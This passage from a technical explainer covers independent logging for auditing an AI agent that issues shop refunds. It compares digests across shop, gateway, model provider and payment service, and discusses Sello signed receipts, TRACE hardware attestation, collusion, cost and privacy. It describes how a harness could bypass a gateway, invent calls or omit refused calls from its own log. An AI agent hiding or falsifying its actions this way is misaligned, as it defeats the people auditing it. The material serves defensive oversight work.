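| Shop's log | Payment service's log | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| H19 | H19 | Both recorded the same refund |
| H20 | H19 | They recorded different details |
| nothing | H19 | The refund is missing from the shop's log |
| H19 | nothing | The shop recorded a refund that the payment service didn't |
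| H19 twice | H19 once | The shop recorded one refund twice |

The calculation is two subtractions, in which each digest on one side can cancel only one on the other:

```
missing from the shop's log = payment service's digests - shop's digests
missing from the payment service's log = shop's digests - payment service's digests
```

If an amount was altered, H19 remains in one result and H20 in the other. If both logs contain the return number in plain text, the auditor can see that the two remaining digests belong to the same return. The digests don't show which field differs, so the auditor has to request the full records, but only for those two.

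A shop with 200 refunds a day would have about 2.3 megabytes of digests a year. On most days, the two sides could compare just one digest of the day's sorted list. They would look at individual refunds only if their digests differed.

The payment service must compute the digest from the request it received. If the harness sent H20 with a request for 49.90 euros and the service copied H20 into its log, the lists would match and the comparison would not reveal the discrepancy.

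Logs can also disagree when nobody has tampered with them. A refund requested just before midnight may appear in the shop's list for Monday and the payment service's list for Tuesday. Two programs may canonicalise the same request differently. The shop should compare only requests it sent, since a refund that the policy denied never reaches the payment service. A mismatch is a reason to look at the full records, but it doesn't identify which side is wrong.

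### Candidates for the second writer

| Second writer | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway | Every call that passes through it | Calls that take another route |
| The model provider | Prompts and the model's replies | What the harness did with a reply |
| The receiving service | The request it received and its answer | Calls to other services, and requests that never arrived |
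| Attested hardware | Which software ran, and a digest of the tool calls that software recorded | Actions by other software, and mistakes in the measured software |

Khare, writing about the recording tool AgentTrace, points out that a proxy records only the requests that pass through it. If the harness has the password for the payment service, it can call the service without going through the gateway. The shop can prevent this by giving the password only to the gateway and blocking the harness's other network connections. Dai and colleagues blocked all connections except the one to their proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. A gateway still wouldn't record a refund that an employee made on the payment service's website.

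The model provider's log is harder for the shop to change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from those 84 runs, and every copy matched their ledger byte for byte. Coverage was worse for cline and opencode, which receive replies as a stream. The provider returned copies of only 192 of cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316. A shop that runs its own model has no outside provider to supply such copies.

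Even a complete provider log shows only what the model requested. If the model requested a refund of 49.90 euros and the harness sent 4.90, the log would still show 49.90. The harness could also make a refund without consulting the model, and the provider would have no record of it.

### Receipts from the receiving service

The payment service carries out the refund, so it is better placed to record it. *Notarized Agents* proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service signs a receipt with its own key. The agent and the company running it don't have that key, so they can't forge a receipt from an honest service.

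Before signing, the service has to find out for whom to encrypt the receipt. Sello puts the owner's public encryption key into the signed token that authorises the agent. The process is then:

1. The agent sends its request and token to the service.
2. The service checks the token's signature and takes the owner's key from it.
3. After carrying out or refusing the request, the service hashes the canonical input and output and writes a receipt with the two digests, the result and the time.
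4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs the encrypted receipt and submits it to a public transparency log.
5. The owner searches the log for a digest of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

The owner can compare the input digests in the receipts with those in the agent's own log if both use the same canonical form. A call in the agent's log without a matching receipt may mean that the agent invented the call, that the service failed to issue a receipt, or that the receipt log did not return it.

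In Sello, the *owner* is whoever deploys the agent, which in the refund example is the shop. This suits a shop that hires another company to run its agent and wants to check on that company. It helps the customer less, because only the shop can decrypt the receipts. *Notarized Agents* suggests encrypting receipts for a regulator as well, and the same method could work for the customer, but nobody has built this extension.

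A service can also issue two receipts for one event. Under Sello, owners should treat receipts as duplicates if they have the same signer, token, action type, digests and time to the second. Two genuine refunds for identical lamps could then count as one if they had no return number and the service processed them within the same second.

The bigger obstacle is adoption, which *Notarized Agents* put at zero in 2026. Services have little reason to do extra work so that someone else can audit an agent. The paper suggests that regulation, higher prices for trusted services or payment systems that require receipts might change this. Until then, the shop would have to rely on whatever ordinary records its payment service provides.

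In *TrustChain Trust* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft, one party writes a proposal and the other writes a linked agreement. For a refund, the shop and the payment service would have matching halves of one record, but this requires the payment service to take part.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can produce evidence about the software they run, which is called *remote attestation*. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the digest, known as a *measurement*, with a key the software can't read. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of an approved version. The processor also encrypts the software's memory so the cloud company's administrators can't read it.

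TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is an open specification for putting such evidence into a signed record. For the refund agent, the record could include the measurement, the policy's digest, whether the software enforced the policy, the number of tool calls, and a digest of the list of calls. Version 0.1 supports hardware from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, but it is a developer preview and may change in incompatible ways.

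OPAQUE, a vendor of confidential-computing software, developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) took over governance of TRACE in August and reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, although downloads don't show how many companies use it in production. The announcement also named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition.

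Attestation can show that the shop ran an approved harness with an approved policy, which would catch a shop that had secretly modified the software. But the harness still writes the list of tool calls, so an unmodified copy of SWE-agent could pass attestation and still leave out the calls it had refused. The evidence also wouldn't cover a refund made by another program on an ordinary server. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, therefore went too far when he told the magazine that widespread use of TRACE would let people prove what agents "actually did".

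Hardware attestation therefore works best with a second writer. The shop could run its gateway on attested hardware and give only that gateway the password for the payment service. A customer who trusts the chip maker and whoever approved the software would then have some reason to trust the gateway, even though the shop operates it.

### Collusion

A gateway run by the shop's own security team wouldn't reassure the customer, because the shop's management could order both that team and the agent's team to change their logs. Similarly, Dai and colleagues had to assume that whoever ran the sandbox was honest, so they also compared the ledger with the provider's copies.

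The shop and the payment service could also collude. If both recorded a refund of 49.90 euros that neither had paid, their digests would match, but the customer's bank statement would not show the payment. The statement is the most useful second record in this dispute because it shows whether the money arrived, and neither the shop nor the payment service writes it.

More independent records make collusion harder, but only if they cover the same event. Records from the model provider, the gateway and the payment service could all show that the agent requested a refund without showing that the customer received it.

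### Cost

The computing overhead is small. Dai and colleagues' proxy took a median of about 1.2 milliseconds per call. Their ledger, which includes a copy of the original records, needed at least 1.08 times the storage of those records alone. In practice it used 2.78 times their storage, because SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent rewrite their whole file after every step and the ledger kept each version.

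A Sello receipt is 467 bytes, regardless of the size of the request. In tests on a laptop, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create one, and an owner could check 100,000 in about 32 seconds. These times don't include sending the receipt to a public log, which the service can do after answering the agent.

People have to investigate the mismatches, and this is probably the larger expense. Dai and colleagues' program, using only the exemptions chosen beforehand, flagged 37 of 115 clean records, mostly because of the harmless final tool output. A shop could expect similar false alarms while it learns how its logs differ from the payment service's. It would do better to start with refunds and other actions where mistakes are expensive than to compare every file the agent reads.

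### Privacy of the second log

A ledger of all model traffic contains every complaint that customers send to the agent, so thieves could steal the complaints from there too. Zhao recommends including only the fields needed to check the claim in the second record, and limiting who can read it and how long to keep it. The return number and the digest are enough for a routine comparison of the refund.

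The shop and the payment service can compute the digest as an HMAC with a shared key, so outsiders can't guess the amount from it. To recompute a digest, an auditor would have to get the key or ask one of the two companies to do it.

Sello encrypts its receipts but leaves some information readable in the public log, including which service signed each one and the digest of the agent's token. An outsider could count how many receipts the payment service signed for the same token, and anyone who had the token could find all of its receipts. The encrypted receipts also stay in the log even if a customer asks the shop to delete their data.

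Keeping less data for less time also limits later audits. If the payment service deletes its September entries before the customer complains in December, the auditor has only the shop's log.
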